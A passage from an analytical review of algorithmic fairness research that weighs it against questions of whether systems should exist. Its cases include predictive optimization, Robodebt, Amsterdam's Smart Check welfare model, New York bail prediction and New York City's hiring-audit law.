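The zero partly reflects how the sample was chosen. These were papers about designing AI systems, and a project whose participants had persuaded the team not to use AI would probably not have produced one. The other figures are harder to attribute to the sampling. Twelve people who had worked on participatory AI projects said they had wanted to do more, but that managers' targets, short grants and the pressure to publish got in the way.

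A newer collection seems to contradict this picture. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) cataloged 131 participatory AI projects and found that people took part in formulating the problem in 85 of them (about 65 percent), in evaluation in 57, in training the model in 16 and in developing it in 9. By comparison, people could shape the system's purpose in only 10 percent of the 80 papers.

Most of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. Mushkani looked mainly for public, civic and humanitarian projects, and left out any without a documented way for people to influence decisions. The study of 80 papers included any AI design project that used participatory methods, even a single round of interviews. Mushkani also recorded the stage at which people took part, which does not establish that their participation changed anything. Like fairness research, Mushkani's collection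 leans toward North America and Europe, partly because the searches were mostly in English and German. Mushkani warns against treating it as a census.

Other reviews are closer to the gloomier finding. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) concludes that experts usually keep control of problem definition and deployment. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) reviewed studies that use imagined futures to explore technology and found that consultation was the most common form of participation, in 21 of 59 works. *The Right to AI* (2025) says that people consulted late often feel their involvement is a token gesture, but it also lists a medical project, designed with patients and clinicians, that reduced diagnostic bias.

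Birhane and colleagues argue that the benefits of participation, such as confidence and new relationships, are gradual and hard to measure. If so, the case for participation is also hard to test. Mushkani suggests that every project record at least who took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced, and how their views reached the people deciding. With such records, researchers could at least count how often a target variable changed after a meeting. To find out whether the change was an improvement, they would need to compare similar projects with and without participants, and follow the people those systems were used to judge.

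### General-purpose models

Participation works best when it is clear whom a system affects. A general-purpose language model may have hundreds of millions of users, who make decisions about many other people. Sloane and colleagues argue that early consultation becomes less useful as a product spreads beyond the setting where people were consulted, and that companies have little incentive to pay for more consultation. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how a global company could use their method.

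One response is to ask the public about a model's general behavior. In Collective Constitutional AI, which *Co-Producing AI* cites, members of the public helped write the principles used to train a language model. People can have useful opinions about how a chatbot should treat them. But a principle written for every user is little help in deciding how a particular clinic should rank its patients, a choice the clinic makes when it writes its instructions. The clinic's own patients are the ones who could question that choice, so the clinic would have to consult them, and it may have neither the staff nor the training to do so.

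Google has continued to work on the problem from the developer's side. In *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI*, Martin (2023) writes as the head of a Google team that makes tools for understanding the social setting of AI products. *SYMBIOSIS* (2025) proposes using system dynamics to help both people and AI systems reason about that setting. A language model could probably draft a causal loop diagram of lending in seconds, which would greatly reduce the work the method requires. However, the model would draw on what people have already written down, and the original reason for inviting borrowers was to learn things that nobody had written down.

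## The case for asking first whether the system should be built

None of the 80 participatory AI projects in the review let participants reject AI as the solution. Some critics think that option should be considered first, and developers who fall into the solutionism trap never consider it. These critics argue that equal treatment is no achievement if a system has no legitimate purpose or doesn't work. Few fairness researchers would deny this, so the disagreement is over how many systems have one of these faults. Critics have documented enough failures to show that people who build high-stakes systems should have to justify them in advance. But they have not shown that prediction is usually worse than the human judgment it replaces, and there is good evidence that it could be better for bail decisions in New York.

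### An audit of a deadly algorithm

Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019), in *A Mulching Proposal*, make the argument as satire. A fictional company grinds old people into food. Its software looks for people over 60 with few social ties, and drones collect them. The paper's narrators audit the software for fairness, accountability and transparency, and discover that it mostly selects white men. The company's engineers gather data on 3,000 more people and retrain it. These are some of the results:

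| Group | Selected before the audit | Selected after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| White women | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| African American women | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| Asian American transgender men | 2.8% | 55.8% |

(The men and women in the top three rows are not transgender.)

The groups are now much closer to parity because the risk has risen for every group in the audit except white men, whose risk is unchanged. On a metric that compares groups, this looks the same as a repair that lowers the highest rate. The company also gives each victim ten seconds to object and sends relatives the serial numbers of the food.

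Near the end, the narrators imagine a critic who says they have treated every fault as a problem of implementation and ignored whether killing old people is wrong. Green (2021) makes the same complaint in earnest in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, arguing that debates about ethics in technology concentrate on how to build better products and neglect whether to build them.

*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), which two of the satirists wrote with new collaborators, mocks pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make language models reflect the values of different communities. The company now surveys 32 communities and counts its model as aligned if the model kills each group at the locally preferred rate. It throws out complaints as outliers. One satisfied resident says, "At least we get a say in how the AI decides to kill." The same criticism applies to participatory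 projects in which people can influence everything except whether the system exists.

An absurd example is enough to prove that fairness is not sufficient, but real systems are harder to judge. A welfare office, for example, has a legitimate reason to look for wrongly paid benefits, so anyone who objects to its software needs a more specific argument.

The AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri proposed a different test in a 2020 essay for *Nature*, *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power*. Words such as "good" and "fair" are so flexible, in Kalluri's view, that a developer can apply them to almost any system, and it is more useful to ask who gains power from a system and who loses it. Software that looks for errors in benefit applications gives officials more power over applicants. Software that looks for people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied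 could use similar data to help those people instead. Once people know who gains power, they still have to judge whether the shift is justified. For example, a tax office gains power when it gets better at catching rich evaders, and many of Kalluri's readers would probably welcome that.

### Predictive optimization and its seven flaws

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) try to identify a whole class of systems that deserve suspicion. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, and using that prediction to make a decision about that individual.

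Some college admissions systems meet all three conditions, and others don't. A college that accepts everyone above a certain test score is applying a fixed rule, without machine learning. One that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers is copying past judgments rather than predicting an outcome. A college that uses machine learning to predict each applicant's first-year grades, and admits those with the best predictions, meets all three conditions.

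The attraction is that the most accurate model supplies the rule, so the college no longer has to argue about what makes a good applicant. To show what can go wrong, Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. Some families move to richer neighborhoods to get better scores. Teenagers who fail can't find out why, and those who pass drive less carefully because they believe they are safe. Wang and colleagues think real systems look more sensible than this one only because people have grown used to them.

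They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization. Wang and colleagues then chose eight with serious consequences to study closely:

| System | What its users want to know | What it predicts | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Rearrest within two years, or a missed court date | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care placement or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
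| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining a firm | Whom to interview or hire |
| EAB Navigate | Risk of dropping out | Varies by school, such as enrollment next fall | Which students to help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook's suicide tool | Suicide risk | Whether someone assessed the person as high-risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
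| Impact Pro | Medical risk | Health-care costs | Who gets extra care |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death, or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure, and at what price |

Facebook's tool fits the definition poorly, since it seems to predict an assessor's judgment and not a future event.

Developers usually promise that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues list seven flaws that undercut those promises. Two are familiar: the target may be a poor proxy, and a calibrated model will have unequal error rates when base rates differ. The other five are:

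- **Good predictions can lead to bad decisions.** Two students may be equally likely to leave school, one because she is failing and the other because her family is moving away. Tutoring can only help the first.
- **The training data may not match the place of use.** The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, a pre-trial tool, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so courts that follow its thresholds detain too many people.
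- **People's lives are hard to predict.** Untrained volunteers predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did, and so did a simple formula with two inputs.
- **Proper appeals cost time and money.** Someone has to explain each decision and review each complaint, which uses up the savings from automation. None of the eight systems seemed to offer people an adequate way to contest a decision.
- **People adapt to the measure.** American officials considered allocating kidneys partly by how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance, which gave people with early kidney disease a reason to neglect their health. That was one reason the proposal failed.

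Wang and colleagues checked eight systems for seven flaws and report evidence for all 56 combinations, but they rate the evidence as concrete in only 22 and as partial or circumstantial in the other 34. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, which outsiders have studied most, account for 12 of the 22. All seven ratings for Velogica are partial. The researchers attribute the partial ratings to secretive developers and a lack of research, and say that a partial rating doesn't mean weak evidence. That may be true of any single rating, but it remains unclear whether the pattern in two well-studied public tools holds for private lenders and insurers.

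The paper's draft calls predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In practice, the developer would have to answer 27 questions about the seven flaws before using a system, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. The 2024 journal version by Wang and colleagues argues more narrowly that a set of concerns makes predictive optimization fail on its own terms. This claim is easier to support because it requires only comparing what developers promised with what they delivered, not a theory of legitimate power.

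Wang and colleagues hold different uses of prediction to different standards. A travel agency that predicts who might want a vacation and advertises to them needs little justification. A court needs much more, because the defendant can't go elsewhere and the decision can put her in jail.

They also suggest replacements. A college or research funder could hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and so at least admit how poorly anyone can predict success. They say a government could go back to published rules, but acknowledge that well-organized groups tend to get rules written in their favor.

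### Accurate predictions that changed little

Wisconsin's public schools provide a rare test of whether good predictions help the people they are about. For about a decade, the state's Dropout Early Warning System has given schools predictions of how likely individual students are to graduate from high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied the results in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023).

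The system was good at ranking students by risk. To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared students just above and below the cutoffs between risk categories, who were nearly alike except for their labels. A higher-risk label may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

The news outlet The Markup gave a much harsher account of the system's accuracy that year. It reported that nearly three quarters of the students the system predicted would not graduate on time did so, and that false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic students. Both accounts can be right. About nine in ten Wisconsin students graduate on time, so if 27 percent of flagged students do not, they are at nearly three times the usual risk, even though most of them will graduate.

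Narrowing the racial gap in false alarms is a reasonable goal for a fairness researcher, but even closing it completely would not have shown the schools whether the warnings helped students. Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores. High-risk students are concentrated in certain schools and districts, and the researchers argue that the state could direct help about as efficiently by choosing those places, even if the individual predictions were highly accurate and the help worked.

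### Systems that don't work, and one that broke the law

Wisconsin's system could at least do what its developers said. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues criticize debates about AI ethics for usually assuming that systems work as claimed. They describe tools that attempt impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a face, as well as engineering mistakes, failures that appear only in use, and sellers who exaggerate what their products can do.

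Epic, a large American health technology company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wang and colleagues compare the company's claims with later results. Accuracy is usually measured by the chance that a tool ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, outside researchers measured 0.63. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

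Fairness metrics do not reliably detect this kind of failure. A welfare office that flagged applicants by coin toss would, on average, satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm can come from a problem that fairness metrics don't address. From 2016, the government used software to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to get an average for each fortnight. If that average was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, they appeared to owe money.

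Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The software would assign her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she would seem to have hidden A$13,000. To clear herself, she might have to find payslips from years earlier, and if she couldn't, the government would pursue the debt.

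Australian law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, so a yearly average could not prove that anyone had been overpaid. Government lawyers had warned about this before the scheme began. In November 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt calculated from a yearly average was unlawful. The judge who approved a later settlement found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, which heard from the families of people who had killed themselves, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

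Someone needed to ask whether the law allowed the calculation. An auditor who compared the rate of false debts between men and women, or among ethnic groups, might have found a gap, but closing it would not have made the debts lawful. The error fell on people whose earnings varied during the year, and they are not a protected group.

Robodebt supports the broader view that an agency should establish its right to automate a decision before it studies how evenly the errors fall. It used ordinary arithmetic, so it doesn't count as predictive optimization and is no evidence against machine learning.

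### Amsterdam's attempt to do everything right

The failure of Amsterdam's Smart Check is more informative than Robodebt's because Amsterdam's officials took a great deal of advice, while Robodebt's officials ignored warnings. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated Smart Check together, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what happened.

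Amsterdam began designing the model in 2019, the year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to prove that a city could do better. Its developers left out postal codes, which can reveal ethnic background, and trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city forecast that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

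Data-protection officials and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the plan, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented the model to the council in the fall of 2021 and responded to its criticism by reducing the number of variables and dropping age. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop, because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

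Amsterdam went ahead with the project. The city's later *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* credits the council with "valuable input" but does not mention that the council wanted the project to end.

A rough calculation illustrates the council's point about proportion. Caseworkers flagged about 7 percent of people, and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong, so about 4 people in every 100 faced a needless investigation. Even a perfect model could have spared only those 4, and it would have had to score all 100 to do so. It might also have caught errors that caseworkers missed, but the council valued that benefit least.

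When the city tested its first model in May 2022, it also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which is unusual. The table combines those results with Lighthouse Reports' findings on later versions.

| Who or what screened the applications | Who was more likely to face a wrongful flag |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Little difference by nationality; still men |
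| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

After the developers reweighted the data, the model looked fairer than the caseworkers and was 20 percent more accurate in internal tests. But the reweighting also widened the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other applicants, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials about this kind of problem. He wrote that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighborhoods. He also objected in principle to using past data to judge how citizens will behave. That objection doesn't quite apply to Smart Check, which looked for errors in applications people had already submitted. Because the model learned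 from caseworkers' labels, it also falls outside the strict definition of predictive optimization, though it had several of the same flaws.

In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and the advantages it had shown in tests disappeared. It led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications. Nobody could say whether it was fairer than the caseworkers, because it had replaced them during the pilot and there were no caseworker results from those months to compare.

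The project's manager wanted about one more year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended it in November. According to Pulitzer Center, he later told the city council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. At the forecast rate of savings, a working model would have paid for itself in about three months, so the money was a smaller problem than the project's failure.

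This history has two reasonable readings. One is that testing worked, because the city found the faults in a small pilot and stopped. The other is that the council was right in March 2022, and the city took another year and a half to confirm it. The pilot's results support both readings, but the council's objection did not depend on those results and would have applied even to a model with no measurable bias. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't apply, which would be a much better use of the technology when judged by Kalluri's question about power.

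The city's Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but in September 2025 the entry still included the claim that the model judged applications better than staff did.

### The decisions that remain without a model

After Amsterdam abandoned the model, it still had to decide whom to investigate, so it went back to its caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told reporters that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, and that many of de Zwart's criticisms applied to them too. This is the strongest argument against cancelling a system, because a biased model leaves records that an auditor can study, while the people it would have replaced may be just as biased without anyone noticing.

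Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process and postponed it several times. A draft letter from the city to the council, apparently written in 2024, lists the existing safeguards: a second employee checks every decision, staff can take a course on prejudice, and the city does not ask applicants about religion or origin. None of these would reveal whether caseworkers treat groups equally. A note in the draft suggests perhaps adding a reference to the Smart Check analysis, which included such a test.

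The comparison does not necessarily persuade benefit recipients. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, says the council had always called the existing process discriminatory but still opposed the model. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which recipients rejected the use of AI in welfare decisions, and promising them a right to appeal raised their trust only slightly.

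The best evidence that a model could improve on people comes from New York City's bail courts. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied about 750,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained a program to predict missed court dates. The paper's headline figures for "crime" refer to these missed dates.

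The judges made some striking mistakes. They released almost half of the defendants the program placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those released missed court. They also jailed many people with much lower predicted risk.

It is hard to measure how much better the program would have done, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. The researchers got around this by using differences between judges. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behavior they could observe. The program picked the riskiest of these to jail, until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge would. The researchers then compared its results with the stricter judge's.

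Judges jailed about 26 of every 100 defendants. The researchers estimated that using the program could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent with the same number jailed, or reduce the number jailed to as few as 15 of every 100 with the same level of missed court dates. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues cite this 42 percent cut in jailing when they argue that better predictions would most help Black and Hispanic defendants. Anyone who rejects such a program in principle has to explain why the 11 defendants who could be released should stay in jail.

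These are simulations, and they assume that courts would follow the program, which may not happen. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied a Kentucky law that required judges to consider risk scores. The law led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Kleinberg and others, who conducted the bail study, also disagree with their critics about what kind of problem bail is. They have argued that some policy choices resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the rain, so a good forecast is all you need. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real policy problem like this. Bail comes fairly close, because jailing a defendant almost guarantees that she will be in court. But if the court releases her, it can still change how likely she is to appear.

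New York has tried this with people accused of minor offenses. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) reports that a clearer summons form and text-message reminders reduced missed court dates by 13 to 21 percent. Neither change required the city to score anyone or decide whom to jail. These people faced less serious charges than the defendants in the bail study, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

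## Does attention to fairness displace the other questions

A team that spends its time equalizing error rates in a bail model may never think of texting defendants reminders of their court dates. Critics of fairness research suspect that this happens often. They argue that fairness work takes effort away from questioning a system's purpose, and that a good result on a fairness test reassures people who should still be worried. Defenders reply that comparing groups led many people to question a system's purpose in the first place. New York City's law on hiring software provides reasonably good evidence of false assurance. The evidence that fairness work displaces other questions is much weaker, because hardly anyone has studied what researchers and developers would have done instead.

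### What researchers write about

Birhane, Ruane and colleagues analyzed 526 papers from the 2018 to 2021 FAccT and AIES conferences in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022). They read each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion. Two people independently labeled 91 percent of the papers and agreed closely. Abeba Birhane also led the critique of participatory AI, with a different team.

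They called a paper concrete if it dealt with an actual technology, group of people or place, and abstract if it relied on thought experiments, universal principles or mathematics alone. They also graded how seriously each paper treated unequal harm. A "strong" paper made such harm its main subject, a "medium" one discussed it at some length, and a "weak" one mentioned it in passing. An "agnostic" paper mentioned no effect on people. They gave a fifth grade, "inadequate", to papers they considered naive or potentially harmful. They also noted whether each paper that discussed unequal harm named the groups affected.

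| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete papers, both conferences | 41% | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| Concrete papers, AIES | 38% | 51% | 32% | 64% |
| Concrete papers, FAccT | 56% | 49% | 68% | 54% |
| Agnostic papers, AIES | 70% | 61% | 39% | 34% |
| Agnostic papers, FAccT | 12% | 32% | 28% | 22% |

The overall rise in concrete papers came mostly from AIES. FAccT's share was about the same in 2021 as in 2018, when it published so few papers that one more or less would have moved the figure by several points.

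Across the four years, 71 percent of the papers were agnostic or weak. The share graded medium or strong tripled, from 12 percent in 2018 to 37 percent in 2021, but most papers still contained little about who gets hurt. Only 37 percent of the weak papers named a group, compared with 89 percent of the strong ones. Researchers who named groups mostly wrote about race and gender.

The critics' best evidence is the team's closer look at papers that cited ProPublica's COMPAS study. Many mentioned the study or its dataset only briefly and then tried to make predictions of reoffending fairer. Most did not ask what "reoffending" means when police are more likely to suspect some people than others, or whether a better tool would leave defendants better off. They mostly accepted the dataset's target variable, although it was open to serious doubt. One paper proposed a new statistical test of fairness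 and tried it on the COMPAS data without discussing the courts that use such scores. Exceptions included a paper by Fogliato and colleagues on racial bias in the arrest records. Birhane and colleagues don't count how many papers questioned the data and how many accepted it.

Their grades are less useful for testing displacement, because papers are graded higher for attention to unequal harm. A paper asking whether an agency had legal authority to use its software could be graded agnostic, and so could a purely mathematical paper on fairness, so the grades can't show which subject was displacing the other. The team acknowledges that some papers fit the scheme badly, including one on what counts as good behavior in China's Social Credit System.

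Some grades also depend on the graders' politics. One paper graded "inadequate" described a project with the Los Angeles city attorney's office to predict who was likely to be arrested again, so that social services could be ready for them. Birhane and colleagues objected that its authors had barely considered how the justice system treats such people. A reader who prefers help to punishment might have graded it higher.

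Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, sorted 95 fairness studies by the stage of a machine learning project they address. A study could count toward more than one stage.

| Stage | Studies, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Problem definition | 6 |
| Data collection and preparation | 25 |
| Model development | 31 |
| Model evaluation | 28 |
| Monitoring and retraining | 34 |

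These studies most often mentioned reweighing, the correction that Amsterdam's developers used, which leaves the target variable unchanged. The critics are therefore right that fairness engineers seldom start with problem formulation. But Nepomuceno and Petrillo searched only for computer science papers that used the words "software" and "fairness", so they could not have found work on problem formulation that doesn't use those words. A low count within fairness research doesn't mean that fairness research has reduced the total amount of such work.

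Many of the critics published at FAccT itself. In 2019, Passi and Barocas presented their work on problem formulation there, and Selbst and colleagues presented their five traps. The paper on AI systems that don't work followed in 2022, and the one on predictive optimization in 2023. ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for 2025 includes "Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems", a study of self-fulfilling predictions, and one on the gap between guidance and practice in involving stakeholders. Titles alone aren't enough to judge how large a share of the papers such work makes up, but the conference clearly accepts it.

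Several critics also began by studying fairness. Barocas and Selbst wrote the best-known article on data mining and discrimination law before each helped write one of those 2019 critiques. Deborah Raji worked on the follow-up to Gender Shades before criticizing the assumption that AI systems work. Work on fairness seems to have led all three to the wider questions. But they are famous partly because they moved on to those questions, and nobody has counted the researchers who spent the same years comparing fairness metrics on the COMPAS dataset.

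### What project teams do

Fairness work can distract only those teams that do it from other questions. In *From Awareness to Action*, Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026) surveyed 73 people who use machine learning in public health research at Dutch institutions. Most worked at universities, hospitals or government bodies.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Their projects included diverse stakeholders to at least a moderate degree | 64% |
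| They defined fairness minimally or not at all at the design stage | 58% |
| They made no attempt, or a minimal one, to reduce bias | 72% |
| They used fairness metrics to look for bias | 14% |
| They did little or no monitoring of fairness | 81% |

The respondents reported few metrics and many stakeholders, the opposite of what one would expect if metrics were crowding out participation. They weren't hostile to fairness, since 84 percent of those who answered would have accepted some loss of accuracy for it. Half said their organization had no training on the subject.

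The comparison is less favorable to participation than it looks. Including diverse stakeholders "moderately" could mean holding one meeting, and respondents could easily claim to have done it. Altamirano and colleagues observed no projects, and they treat their figures as exploratory because they had no complete list of people to sample from. People who care about fairness were probably more likely to answer.

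The respondents' definitions of fairness give the critics some support. Twenty-nine percent wrote about equal treatment and 27 percent about protected traits, while 14 percent mentioned standards or processes. The researchers classed no answers under context and accountability. A manager who tells a team of such respondents to "make it fair" will probably get, at most, a comparison of groups.

The survey data could support a better test. If respondents who defined fairness carefully involved fewer outsiders than other respondents did, that would suggest displacement; if they involved more, the two concerns probably go together. Altamirano and colleagues report the answers to each question separately, but they have the individual responses and could check. With 73 respondents, they could detect only a large difference.

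The same doubt applies to fairness toolkits, which are software packages that compute metrics and adjust models. A toolkit that begins with a finished dataset gives its user no reason to reconsider the target. But few of these respondents used metrics, and Nepomuceno and Petrillo judged that most of the methods they reviewed were still some way from ready for industry. Toolkits also don't have to be about metrics. Krafft and colleagues, whom Birhane and colleagues praise, worked with community organizers on an auditing toolkit that people can use when deciding whether to deploy a system.

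### New York's bias audits

Laws that make fairness testing compulsory are a better place to look for false assurance. New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, and *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. Employers must commission an independent audit every year and post a summary of it, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They must also tell candidates about the tool, what it assesses, and how to ask for a different selection process.

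The audit centers on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the women's impact ratio is

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

which just meets the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to meet it. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.30 can publish the result and keep using the software, although the city's ordinary discrimination law still applies.

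Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cutoff. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large gap in selection rates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. The employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men. The selection rates are 16 percent for men and 4 percent for women, a ratio of 0.25 that would not appear in the audit.

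Missing data causes a similar problem. Return to the example of the 50 men and 40 women, and suppose that another 50 applicants did not state their sex. Let s be the number of women known to have advanced, n the number known to have applied, and x the number of applicants whose sex is unknown. If all of the unknown applicants were women, the women's true selection rate would lie between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

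or between 40/150 and 90/150. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.50 gives an impact ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. The published figure would still be 0.80.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 116, in 44 reports. In 83 percent of the audits, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants, and sometimes for most of them. More than half of the audits (53 percent) reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. The researchers also calculated ranges like the one above. In the worst case, where everyone with missing data belongs to the same group, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 percent when they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the rest.

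Other omissions are part of the law's design. Auditors don't have to examine age, disability or pregnancy, and they may leave out any racial group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. They can pool data from several employers, so a company may post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, they can use test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which reveals nothing about the actual product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

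None of the required figures shows whether high scorers do the job well, so an employer could comply fully without learning whether the software is useful.

Companies have nevertheless presented these audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case of it failing one. Early news coverage said that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", but the law has never required that.

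This is strong evidence that companies make reassuring claims based on poor tests, but not that anyone believed those claims. Job seekers may not even have seen the audits, since employers posted them in different parts of their websites, and *Null Compliance* concluded that the audits were of limited use to ordinary applicants.

### Weak compliance and what followed

Most employers have published no audit. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report says that over 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software falls outside the law. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and the employer decides whether it meets any of these conditions. As a result, outsiders can't tell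 whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, which is what the title of *Null Compliance* refers to.

The city did little to find out. DLA Piper summarizes a December 2025 audit in which the state comptroller examined enforcement by New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department.

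The law's focus on fairness explains at most part of this. Local Law 144 also contains duties about process, because employers must notify candidates and tell them how to ask for an alternative. *Null Compliance* found only 13 of these notices, the same as the number of audit reports. A law that required employers to justify a tool's purpose would probably have failed too if employers could decide whether it applied to them and the city seldom checked.

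Some later events fit the defenders' view that attention to fairness leads to other questions. Because employers had to publish some information, Gerchick and colleagues could show what was missing and propose better rules, including more access for auditors and a public archive. The New York City Council also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, a much broader subject than selection rates by race and sex. But the council may have ordered the study for reasons unrelated to the audits.

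Enforcement may also improve. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. Stricter checks would make the audits more accurate, but the audits would still cover only what the law requires.

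### Whether company money changes the subject

The argument that companies benefit from a focus on bias implies that their money steers researchers toward metrics. Showing this would require evidence that the money changed what people studied. Counting the researchers who work for technology companies, or the companies that sponsor a conference, would show only that the companies are present.

Nepomuceno and Petrillo describe software fairness research as largely academic, with limited collaboration from industry, yet it concentrates on models and testing. Academics evidently prefer technical questions even without company colleagues. But company money could still influence which questions they choose, through grants, past internships and hopes of a future job, which a list of authors' employers leaves out.

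The evidence of influence on the New York law is clearer. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) studied public comments on the city's rules and interviewed auditors. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the findings, industry lobbying shaped which tools the law covers and the decision to leave out traits such as age and disability. Here companies narrowed the fairness requirement itself rather than using fairness to distract the city from a larger question. This suggests that they found even a limited audit unwelcome.

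A study of research funding could follow academics before and after they receive company money and record whether their topics change. Comparing those who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one would be better, because the two groups would have started with similar interests.

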